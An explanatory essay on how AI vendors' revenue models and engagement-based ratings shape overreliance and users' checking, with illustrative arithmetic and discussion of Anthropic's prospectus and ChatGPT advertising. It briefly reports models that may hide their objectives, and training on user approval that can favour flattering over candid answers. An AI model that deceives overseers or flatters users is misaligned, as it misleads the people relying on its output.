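# How AI vendors' commercial incentives to increase adoption and reduce friction affect safe use

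## Why a vendor can gain when users do not check

Companies that sell AI products generally earn more when more people use them, more often and for more of their work. Safe use often depends on steps that slow people down, such as opening a source, reading a warning or reviewing an action before approving it. Removing such a step may make a product more popular and its mistakes harder to catch, or it may just remove a nuisance. The result depends on how often the product is wrong, how serious its mistakes are, and whether the user has a fair idea of either.

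The vendor is the company that develops or sells an AI product. A customer organisation is a firm or public body that buys the product for its staff or clients, and the user is the person who works with it and may act on its output. Adoption means how many people use a product, how often, and for how large a share of their tasks. Deployment safety here means avoiding harm from a product in actual use. It differs from a model's test score because harm also depends on whether users catch mistakes before acting on them. A fairly accurate assistant whose mistakes go unnoticed can do more harm than a poor one whose mistakes are caught.

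For example, a building firm might pay for an AI assistant. The firm's bookkeeper gives it a folder of invoices and credit notes and asks how much the firm owes a supplier. The assistant returns a total with a short, fluent explanation. She can pay that total right away or compare it with the invoices first. Comparing them is verification, which means checking an output or action against evidence before relying on it. Verification is a kind of friction, which is any step that takes the user time or effort.

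If the total is wrong and she pays it, she has overrelied. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong output or delegating something that should not have been delegated. The paper also separates reliance, which is what a person does, from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone short of time may rely on a tool she does not much trust. Underreliance is the opposite failure, where the total was right and she rejected it or never asked for it. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

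Professionals also overrely on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues point to lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The researchers also used three language models to sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found that cases involving overreliance had grown in number as AI spread, but had remained a steady share of the total over the past decade. This trend is suggestive at best, because the models may have misclassified some reports and the database includes only incidents that people notice and report.

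### What a buyer can see

In a textbook market, a vendor would have no commercial reason to be careless. In the ideal case described by Daughety and Reinganum (2010) in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, buyers can see how much care a seller takes, and they subtract the harm they expect from the price they are willing to pay. A seller who saves money by taking less care therefore loses it through a lower price. Even if courts never hold the seller liable for accidents, the seller chooses the level of care that is best for everyone concerned, and a monopolist chooses the same level as a competitive firm. This result depends on buyers being able to see how much care the seller takes. Rasmusen (2019), in *Asymmetric Information*, calls this the hidden assumption behind the usual case for markets: the better seller wins only if buyers know which seller is better.

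Economists classify goods by how easily buyers can judge their quality. Shoppers can judge clothes before buying them and wine after drinking it, a distinction that Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace to Phillip Nelson's work of 1970. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Repairs are the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer still worries after the repair and the bill, because she cannot tell whether she needed the work or whether the mechanic did it.

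Some of what an AI product does is easy to judge. A bookkeeper sees at once that the assistant is quick and writes well, and a programmer soon finds out if generated code will not run. But the bookkeeper can check whether a total is right only by doing much of the work she hoped to save, and if an error makes her overpay by a modest amount, she may never notice. In that respect the product is a credence good. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) classifies paid language-model services the same way and cites misconduct by sellers in other markets where buyers cannot verify what they are getting, including carmakers who falsified emissions data.

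When buyers can't see quality, sellers also gain less from improving it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered markets in which buyers judge each item by the average of its kind. A seller who improves quality raises that average a little, and most of the benefit goes to other sellers. Akerlof's used-car example shows that trade can stop entirely. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p, only owners of cars worth p or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. That car is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys. If everyone could see quality, all the cars could be sold, because each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

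Unlike used cars sold by strangers, AI assistants have brand names, and their market is not expected to vanish soon. But Akerlof's point about the weak link between quality and sales still applies to them. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) measured that link in *When Life Gives You AI*, an experiment with 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision alone or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, while earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. The experiment varied how many of the ten systems were bad. One group saw only the systems' names, while another also saw an accuracy label that exposed two thirds of the bad systems.

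Participants in these two groups together delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems in ten were bad, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. This drop was much too small, since with nine bad systems in ten, delegating lost money on average, with or without the accuracy label. Participants also got feedback after every decision, far more than the bookkeeper gets, yet their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved. The label barely changed how much people delegated, but it did change which systems they picked, which led to roughly one extra correct answer in ten when three systems in ten were bad. The market in the study was artificial (the pool changed after each round, so nobody could get to know one product), but in such a market, the quality of a vendor's system would have little effect on how many customers it gained or lost.

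Buyers in both Akerlof's model and the ideal market have correct beliefs about average quality, but real buyers may misjudge even that. According to Daughety and Reinganum, Michael Spence showed in 1977 that competition alone does not produce the right level of care when consumers over- or underestimate a product's safety. These buyers subtract the wrong amount for expected harm from what they will pay, so the price no longer gives sellers the right signal.

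### When a check is worth making

The following example uses numbers to show how a wrong belief leads to unsafe use. The figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe any actual product.

A check costs something and sometimes prevents a loss. Let e be the error rate, L the loss when the user acts on an error, d the share of errors that a check catches, and c the cost of a check. Checking pays when

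d × e × L > c.

Suppose the assistant gets 5% of the bookkeeper's totals wrong and each wrong total costs the firm $400. An unchecked total then costs the firm $20 on average. Comparing a total with the invoices takes $10 of her time and catches 80% of errors, which saves $16 on average, so she should check. A checked total costs $14 on average, $10 for the check and $4 for the errors it misses.

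However, she acts on her perceived error rate, which is how often she believes the assistant is wrong. If she believes it is 2%, she calculates that a checked task costs $11.60 and an unchecked one $8, so she stops checking. Her reasoning is sound given that belief, but each unchecked task actually costs her $20.

In this example, a check saves exactly the $10 it costs when the error rate is 3.125%. A bookkeeper who made a smaller misjudgement and believed the rate was 4% would keep checking and lose almost nothing. The full loss occurs as soon as the perceived rate falls below 3.125%, because the bookkeeper then stops checking.

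In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who also chooses how long to check, with each extra minute less likely than the last to turn up a defect. In one example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but takes up ten hours if nobody finds it. Checking then takes more time than it saves, on average, when the error rate is below about 0.85%. Above that rate, a worker with accurate beliefs lets defects through at the same rate however good the AI is, because she checks for less time as it improves. A better model makes her faster, but her finished work has fewer defects only when the model becomes good enough not to check, or when something else changes, such as checking getting quicker or the stakes rising. Rising accuracy alone may therefore not make deployment safer.

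Lijo also tested whether a false belief about the error rate is enough to stop a reviewer from checking. The reviewer was an AI, a Claude model, that reviewed one-page financial briefs and could look up any of nine lines in the companies' filings. Three in ten drafts contained a planted wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It corrected the error in every review where it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the missed errors came from skipped lookups. The prompt stated the price of a lookup and of an error, and in a companion test almost every review checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point. People are rarely given those prices at work, so the experiment is better evidence for the logic of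 the rule than for how people will behave there.

### What the vendor gains and what the user loses

To bring in the vendor, suppose the firm has 100 tasks that it could delegate, worth evenly between $0 and $100 each after paying for the assistant. The bookkeeper delegates a task when it is worth more than she expects errors and checks to cost. For simplicity, she and the firm count as one party, and the vendor earns a margin of $0.50 on each delegated task. (Actual pricing is more varied, and the way a vendor charges changes the incentive.)

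| Illustrative example, 100 possible tasks | Informed user | Misled user |
|---|---|---|
| Believed error rate (true rate 5%) | 5% | 2% |
| Checks delegated tasks? | Yes | No |
| Expected cost per task | $14 | $8 |
| Actual cost per task | $14 | $20 |
| Tasks delegated | 86 | 92 |
| Loss from errors | $344 | $1,840 |
| User's net benefit | $3,698 | $3,128 |
| Vendor's margin | $43 | $46 |

The vendor gains $3 from the misunderstanding and the user loses $570. Most of the loss, $516, comes from the 86 tasks that she would have delegated anyway and now leaves unchecked. The other $54 comes from the six additional tasks, which are worth $11 on average and cost her $20 each.

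The vendor could also earn the extra $3 honestly, by cutting the true error rate to 2%. An informed user would then delegate the same 92 tasks, rightly leave them unchecked, and be $534 better off than before. The vendor's revenue is the same in both cases because it depends on the error rate the user believes. If changing that belief costs less than improving the product, the vendor makes more profit by changing the belief.

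A vendor can gain in this way without lying, by leaving users' flattering impression of the product uncorrected. Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, extended Spence's model to sellers who can influence what buyers believe. If customers overrate a product, the seller can spend money to correct them, but must then lower the price or offer a better warranty to make the sale. The seller can instead spend money to inflate the belief further and charge more. In their short-run model, misleading advertising can be profitable and informative advertising never is, under competition as well as monopoly. They gave the example of refrigerator and freezer makers, who had running-cost figures or could easily have got them, but generally did not give them to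 customers. Scheffman and Appelbaum acknowledge that the model leaves out the illegality of deceptive advertising and the further reason not to deceive that a seller has when it has a reputation to protect.

The vendor's $3 gain would be easy to cancel. The misled user's errors cost $1,496 more than the informed user's, so a vendor that had to bear 0.2% of error losses, by contract or by law, would gain nothing from the misunderstanding. The incentive is stronger if honesty would lose the customer altogether, as it might when a rival lets people believe its error rate is 2% and the honest vendor admits to 5%. Then the whole $46 is at stake, and the vendor would have to bear 2.5% of the $1,840 in losses before deception became unprofitable. Both shares are low because the vendor's margin is tiny compared with the user's losses. With a margin of $5 a task, they would be ten times as large,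 2% and 25%.

A vendor can also make money by making checks cheaper, and removing this kind of friction can benefit the user too. Suppose the assistant showed each invoice line next to the figure it produced, and the bookkeeper's comparison cost $5 instead of $10. A checked task would cost $9 in total, an informed user would delegate 91 tasks, and the vendor would earn an extra $2.50. That is nearly as much as the vendor gains from the misunderstanding, and the user gains about $440 instead of losing $570. Cheaper checks also partly protect users from false beliefs. Even a user who thinks the error rate is 2% expects a check to save $6.40, which is more than $5, so she keeps checking.

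So the vendor's and the user's interests partly align. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that users who seek out reliable output give a vendor that wants subscriptions a reason to supply it. It also warns that when a model sounds confident and users don't know how it works, a vendor that profits from engagement can shape what they believe, sometimes planting false beliefs without their noticing. In the bookkeeper's case, the vendor gains sales by making the product reliable in ways she can see, but beyond that it gains them by making the product appear reliable.

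### The cost of too much doubt

The bookkeeper should not check at all if the error rate is below 3.125%. Suppose the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, but she has read about invented court cases and believes the rate is 10%. She checks everything and expects each task to cost $18, so she delegates 82 tasks. An informed user would delegate 92 and check none of them. Her excess caution costs her about $345 (illustrative, like the other figures). Most of that is time spent on checks that are not worth making, and about $50 comes from useful work she never delegated.

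The vendor loses $5 in this case, so its commercial interest matches the user's. Telling her the truth would help both of them. So would removing a confirmation box that makes her stop over every total, since friction does not always protect the user. Scheffman and Appelbaum found that sellers in their model would not pay to correct buyers' pessimism either, but the result depends on a warranty that pays out more than the buyer's loss. Pessimists overvalue such a warranty, so correcting them would lose the sale. Scheffman and Appelbaum call this situation unusual.

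People do underuse good systems. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, a further group of 30 participants could see which of the ten systems was the good one. Almost anyone would have earned more by delegating every decision to it, but they delegated only 57.7% and earned about a fifth less than full delegation would have earned them. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and leftover distrust may explain this. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chat assistants, argues that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance and gets less attention from researchers. It cites work in which people kept rejecting predictions substantially more accurate than their own, even when those predictions came with explanations.

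Whether overestimating an AI's reliability is as bad as underestimating it depends on the stakes. In Lijo's model, the loss from believing the AI is ten times more reliable than it is is nearly five times the loss from believing it is ten times less reliable, because an overlong check wastes minutes while a missed defect wastes hours. But that comparison covers only delegated work, so it leaves out tasks that people never delegate because they doubt the AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the choices to delegate and to check together. When its simulated workers believed that an AI with 65% accuracy was right 70% of the time, they delegated too much, and AI made their work worse in a wider range of situations. Pessimistic beliefs reduced harmful delegation, but also some useful delegation.

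### Learning, other people and uneven tasks

The bookkeeper's example leaves out at least three things that matter in practice, the most obvious being that people learn from the errors they find. A user who delegates 92 tasks without checking will get between four and five wrong totals on average, when she expected about two. If she found each one within a week, she would soon raise her estimate of the error rate, and the vendor's $3 gain would not last.

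People who don't check an AI's answers are less likely to discover that they should. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the AI and verify. They get accurate information about the AI only when they verify. Unverified use gives them a noisier and overly optimistic signal, because an unnoticed error looks like a success. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. Many smooth interactions increase reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to bring it back down. The paper is a perspective piece with a schematic curve and no measurements, but its idea fits the Erlei experiment, where beliefs hardly changed even with feedback every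 round.

Learning an AI product's error rate is also slow for one person. By a statistical rule of thumb that Lijo uses, a user would have to check 95 tasks in a row thoroughly, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 3.125%. A vendor with thousands of customers could gather that evidence in a day.

Users may also skip checks when some of the harm falls on other people. In the example, the firm bears the full $400. Suppose half of it falls on the supplier instead, who gets too little money and spends weeks chasing the rest. A check now saves the bookkeeper's firm only $8, less than the check costs, so she stops making it. The unchecked task still costs the firm and the supplier $20 in total, against $14 with a check. Telling her the error rate would not change her decision, because she already knows it and her firm would pay for the whole check while the supplier got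 half the benefit. It is not always clear who counts as an outsider. Daughety and Reinganum mention the smoker's family, who breathe the smoke but don't buy the cigarettes.

AI experts see a similar mismatch across AI risks in general. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility for acting on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The paper concludes that this misaligns incentives, since those best placed to reduce the risks are not the most exposed to them. These findings are opinions, and most of the 24 risks have little to do with checking an answer.

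Finally, error rates vary by task, so an average of 5% could mean 1% on nine tasks out of ten and 41% on the tenth. A user who could identify the hard tasks would check only those. If she delegated everything and checked this way, her average cost per task would be about $8, compared with $14 for checking every task. She would meet less friction and be safer as a result. A user who cannot identify the hard tasks is at greater risk than the average suggests, because she learns from nine tenths of her tasks that the assistant is almost never wrong.

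In an experiment that Lijo reanalyses, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen to resemble ordinary consulting work but to be one that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, handled badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A third group, who had GPT-4 and an introduction to using it well, were the fastest at 26.2 minutes and the least accurate at 60%. By Lijo's calculation, the time saved was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took a consultant less than about 48 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged it correctly and seen little reason to check, since a mistake in an experiment doesn't harm a client. Lijo concludes that the published data cannot separate the two explanations,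 but that a study could do so by varying the stakes or telling participants the true error rate.

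## What subscriptions, usage fees and advertising reward

The bookkeeper's vendor earned $0.50 on every task she delegated, so more delegation always meant more profit. Few vendors charge exactly this way. Under some contracts, an extra task costs the vendor money, and under others, the vendor earns money from it only if someone clicks on an advertisement or agrees that the task succeeded.

### What one more task is worth

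Let n be the number of tasks a user delegates in a month and k the vendor's cost of running one, which is mostly computing. Leaving aside fixed costs such as training the model, the vendor's monthly profit from that user is:

- F − kn under a flat subscription at price F
- S − kn under a seat licence, where an employer pays S for each member of staff
- (p − k)n under a usage fee of p per task
- (a − k)n under advertising that brings in a per answer on average
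- wm − kn under payment per outcome, where w is the fee for a success and m is the number of tasks that count as successes

The table applies these formulas to made-up prices, with k set at $0.10. The last two columns use the earlier example of the bookkeeper, who checked her 86 tasks when she knew the true error rate was 5% and left 92 tasks unchecked when she believed the rate was 2%.

| Revenue model (illustrative prices) | Profit from one more task | Informed user, 86 tasks | Misled user, 92 tasks |
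|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription, $20 a month | −$0.10 | $11.40 | $10.80 |
| Seat licence, $25 a month | −$0.10 | $16.40 | $15.80 |
| Usage fee, $0.60 a task | $0.50 | $43.00 | $46.00 |
| Advertising, $0.15 an answer | $0.05 | $4.30 | $4.60 |
| $0.60 for each total the user accepts | $0.48 to $0.50 | $40.94 | $46.00 |
| $0.60 for each total an auditor finds correct | $0.47 | $40.42 | $43.24 |

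With a flat subscription, the vendor earns $0.60 a month less from the misled user than from the informed one. The vendor wants subscribers to keep paying. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months, and if 5% cancel, for twenty. Suppose a new feature leads the informed user to delegate ten more tasks a month, which costs the vendor $1 a month, and cuts her monthly chance of cancelling from 10% to 5%. Her value to the vendor over her whole subscription rises from $114 to $208.

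A seat licence works the same way from month to month, except that the employer pays and the employee uses the product. An unused seat is the most profitable kind until the contract comes up for renewal. The employer may then check how many staff opened the product, which is one reason for licence-use targets.

Vendors usually measure usage in tokens, the fragments of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that a language model reads and writes. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the company-research firm Sacra. If the folder of invoices came to 30,000 tokens and the reply to 1,000, the bookkeeper's firm would pay $0.14. Having the model reread the folder to check its total would cost the firm up to $0.14 more, and the vendor would profit from that too. Under a flat subscription,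 the second pass would only add to the vendor's costs. The vendor earns nothing under either arrangement from the bookkeeper comparing the total with the invoices herself.

Under payment per outcome, the vendor earns nothing from a failure, so how safe the arrangement is depends on who decides what counts as one. If a total counts as a success whenever the bookkeeper accepts it, the vendor loses $0.60 on each error she catches but keeps it on each one she misses. It then gains $5.06 a month from her misunderstanding, compared with $3 under the usage fee. Cutting the true error rate from 5% to 2% would earn it nothing from a user who does not check. If an auditor decides which totals are successes, that improvement is worth $1.66 a month to the vendor, although it still gains $2.82 when the bookkeeper delegates too much. A customer-service contract could have the same problem if it treats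 a complaint as resolved when the customer does not write back, because people who gave up would count as successes.

### How Anthropic earns its money

Anthropic had to disclose its finances in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus before selling shares to the public. Sacra, citing the amended prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, with 79% from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months brought in 74% of the past year's revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. Net revenue retention was about 900%, which means customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much.

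About four fifths of Anthropic's revenue grows directly with the amount of work customers hand over. Some of the rest grows in steps, because heavy users of the basic $20-a-month Claude subscription can move up to plans at $100 or $200. The self-service plan for businesses charges $20 a seat plus a fee for every token used. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that non-coding users of the business product average just under $75 a month, so the seat can be the smaller part of the bill. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects the company to drop subscriptions altogether.

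The cost of an extra task, k in the formulas, depends on how much computing power the vendor has to spare. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, and a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). When capacity is that scarce, a heavy user on a flat fee is expensive to serve. But Anthropic has also signed long-term commitments of about $895 billion, and Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within a year, more than twice the revenue of the previous nine months. When a vendor owes that money regardless of usage, an extra task costs it very little and idle capacity earns nothing. Long commitments therefore give vendors more reason to increase usage under every revenue model, including flat subscriptions.

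Revenue also depends on new models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, calculates that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Delaying a release by a few months for more safety work could therefore cost billions of dollars.

### What the prospectus says about safety and profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to pursue more than profit. The company tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The duty to balance these interests does not specify how much profit the directors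 should give up for a given gain in safety.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks Anthropic is downplaying to investors both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company would give up more profit than the prospectus suggests.

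About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing describe threats to its business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). These threats include models that get better at hiding their objectives, which could make misbehaviour harder to measure, and accidents too large for the insurance industry to cover. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when safety and sales conflict.

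According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Stricter enforcement would put that revenue, between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at risk. The estimate includes breaches of commercial terms as well as dangerous uses, so the share from dangerous uses could be much smaller.

Anthropic did lose business over one restriction. It would not let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the dispute may put off other customers too, according to Nolan. This is evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for a principle about what customers may do with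 its models. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept fewer sales so that ordinary users checked the models' work more.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, business contracts, usage fees and, since 9 February 2026, advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the ads went first to adults in the United States who used the free tier or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Within six weeks, the ads were earning money at a rate of more than $100 million a year from over 600 advertisers, according to a Reuters figure repeated in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*.

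ChatGPT's annualised ad revenue reached $1 billion by 31 August, when ads were running in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, OpenAI reported 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the annualised rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the $3 billion rate may have been a holiday peak.

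Even $3 billion a year is only about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with $96 a year for a Go subscription. That average includes people who never see an ad, so those who do bring in more. OpenAI has told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to a source familiar with the presentations (Axios, 2026). Spread over today's users, $100 billion would be about $83 each, or 33 times the December rate. OpenAI could approach that figure by adding users, showing more ads, charging more for them, or getting more conversations to end in a purchase.

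In most campaigns, advertisers pay by the click or have OpenAI's system aim for results such as sales. An extra question is therefore worth much more to OpenAI when the user is about to buy something than when she is adding up invoices. OpenAI may also lose ad revenue when users check answers elsewhere. In its August announcement, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a place where people discover products, weigh them up and decide in a single experience. A shopper who leaves to compare prices or read independent reviews is verifying the answer, and she may never come back to click on the ad.

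### Two positions on advertising

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles before the launch. Advertising is meant to serve the company's mission by paying for wider access. Ads do not influence answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate. Advertisers do not see conversations. Users can turn off personalisation and will always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI also says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

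Anthropic rejects even ads that are kept apart from the answers. *Claude is a space to think* argues that such ads would still give Anthropic a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, for example, an assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have to consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic adds that in earlier ad-funded products, the incentive tended to grow once revenue targets depended on it.

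OpenAI's best defense of ads is that somebody has to cover the cost of free users. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many could not or would not pay for it. Anthropic concedes that refusing ads involves trade-offs and that other companies might reasonably choose differently. It also gives up less than OpenAI would by refusing them, since businesses provide roughly 80% of its revenue, and it has used the refusal as a selling point in a Super Bowl campaign.

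Anthropic overstates its case when it writes that "Claude’s only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Its argument about short conversations also applies to its own token fees, because the company earns less when a model solves a problem in one pass than when it needs five. Customers who watch their bills have a reason to notice the extra passes, unlike people who use a free product, so the token incentive is easier to resist than the advertising one.

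Outsiders can check some of these promises on screen, including whether Claude shows ads, whether ChatGPT puts them next to conversations about health or politics (OpenAI said it would not during the test), and whether they are clearly labeled. The Pixel Envy blog post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* already disputes the clarity of the labels, calling the ads barely distinguished from the answers. Anthropic's prospectus supports its position more firmly than a blog post can, because a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising business in it and no plan for one. But Anthropic has said only that it will be open about its reasons if it changes its mind, so the filing does not rule out ads in the future.

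It is much harder to tell whether ads influence answers. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret what a user wants over several messages, run the auction between advertisers and place the ad. Information therefore flows from the conversation to the advertising system, but users cannot see whether any flows back. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust that accuracy comes before profit in a model's answers if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI denies that advertising affects answers at all, and the Center's question is not evidence that it does.

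OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. It did not define those measures or publish figures. Even if trust held steady, the answers could still be biased, because users who cannot detect a bias have no reason to trust the product less.

An experiment would be more convincing, but OpenAI's launch announcements include no comparison of answers with and without sponsorship. Outside researchers could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and track companies that never advertise to account for other changes in the model. Comparing free accounts with ad-free paid ones would be quicker but less reliable, because the two may run different models. Either test could reveal favouritism towards particular advertisers, but a general drift towards talking about things to buy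 would be harder to detect.

The promise about time spent is the hardest to check because it concerns the targets OpenAI sets for its own staff. It is also narrow, since a company could keep it while trying to increase the number of messages or clicks, or the return rate, which can determine whether a new model version is released. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, suggests that a cynic could read the principle about access as a plan to increase use, then make more money from that use, and call the result access.

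### Why subscriptions still reward frequent use

A vendor that earned money only from subscriptions would have little reason to make its product talkative. Once a subscriber has paid for the month, another half hour of conversation uses the vendor's computing power and brings in no extra revenue.

A vendor that charges a subscription still wants the subscriber to come back, because people tend to cancel what they have stopped using. But regular use is a poor guide to whether the product serves her well. A confirmation box that annoys her every day might affect whether she renews, while an error she never notices will not. Subscriptions can therefore favour removing friction even though they do not reward long sessions.

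Free tiers add to this incentive, because a free user becomes profitable only if she sees ads or relies on the product enough to pay for more of it. ChatGPT's free users can opt out of ads, but they then get fewer messages a day. Go subscribers see ads even though they pay, and OpenAI has not ruled out ads in other paid tiers, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

Investors reward frequent use too. The same article notes that OpenAI announced record numbers of weekly and monthly active users without giving the numbers or saying how many users paid. Anthropic's headline figure is annualised revenue. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026), the company multiplies the last 28 days of sales to usage-billed customers by 13, then adds monthly subscription revenue multiplied by 12. An extra $100 million of usage in those four weeks therefore adds $1.3 billion to the figure,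 even if customers don't sustain it. Subscriptions give vendors less reason to prolong a session, but free tiers, renewals and investors still give them reason to encourage frequent use.

### Customers who resist the bill

Usage fees restrain use in a way that advertising does not, because the customer organisation sees what each task costs. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of consumption costs. It advises customers to avoid long contracts and find out where rising usage charges could hurt them. Customers can cut back quickly because they have committed to relatively little future spending. Anthropic's contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

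Vendors have responded by making each task cheaper. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers would then have to delegate about two thirds more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue level. The company estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. OpenAI has offered Californian public agencies its business product with no monthly fee per user and a 50% discount on usage. Lower costs per task encourage customers to delegate more, so resistance to costs may limit spending without limiting use.

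It is unclear how much usage fees restrain use. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to stronger competing models and users' dislike of several Claude releases. Forrester does not say in the same passage how many organisations cut back or which tasks they dropped. The choice of tasks matters for safety. A firm can save money by no longer using AI for work that was never worth delegating, which would reduce overreliance. It can also save money by cancelling the second pass in which a model checks its own work, because the bill shows the charge for each pass but not the errors that pass would have caught.

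## How usage figures and user ratings shape models and releases

A vendor needs to know which version of its model people will keep using, whatever it charges for. It can ask users to rate answers, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each one, or it can track whether they come back. The vendor can use this information to train the model and to choose which version to release.

User ratings can serve as a reward signal in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives a model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several such signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

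Before a release, a vendor can run an A/B test, giving different users different versions of a model and comparing the users' ratings and behaviour. The comparison often includes engagement metrics such as daily active users, session length or the share of people who return the next day. User approval can therefore influence a model twice. Training on ratings makes likeable answers more common, and the vendor then uses the A/B test to select the most likeable version.

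### What a rating records

Users can rate only what they notice. Suppose users like the bookkeeper notice one wrong total in five (another made-up figure). If the vendor cuts the true error rate from 5% to 2%, the number of errors they notice falls from ten per thousand answers to four. If the assistant asks them to double-check a smudged invoice in a hundred of those thousand answers, they notice all hundred requests. A vendor that relied on ratings alone would learn much more about how annoying its warnings are than about how often its totals are wrong.

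Vendors combine ratings with other signals, so the weights matter a lot. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer does, by 0.72 to 0.68. The two tie when approval counts for a third. A modest change in the weights can reverse which answer training favours, even if every signal is useful.

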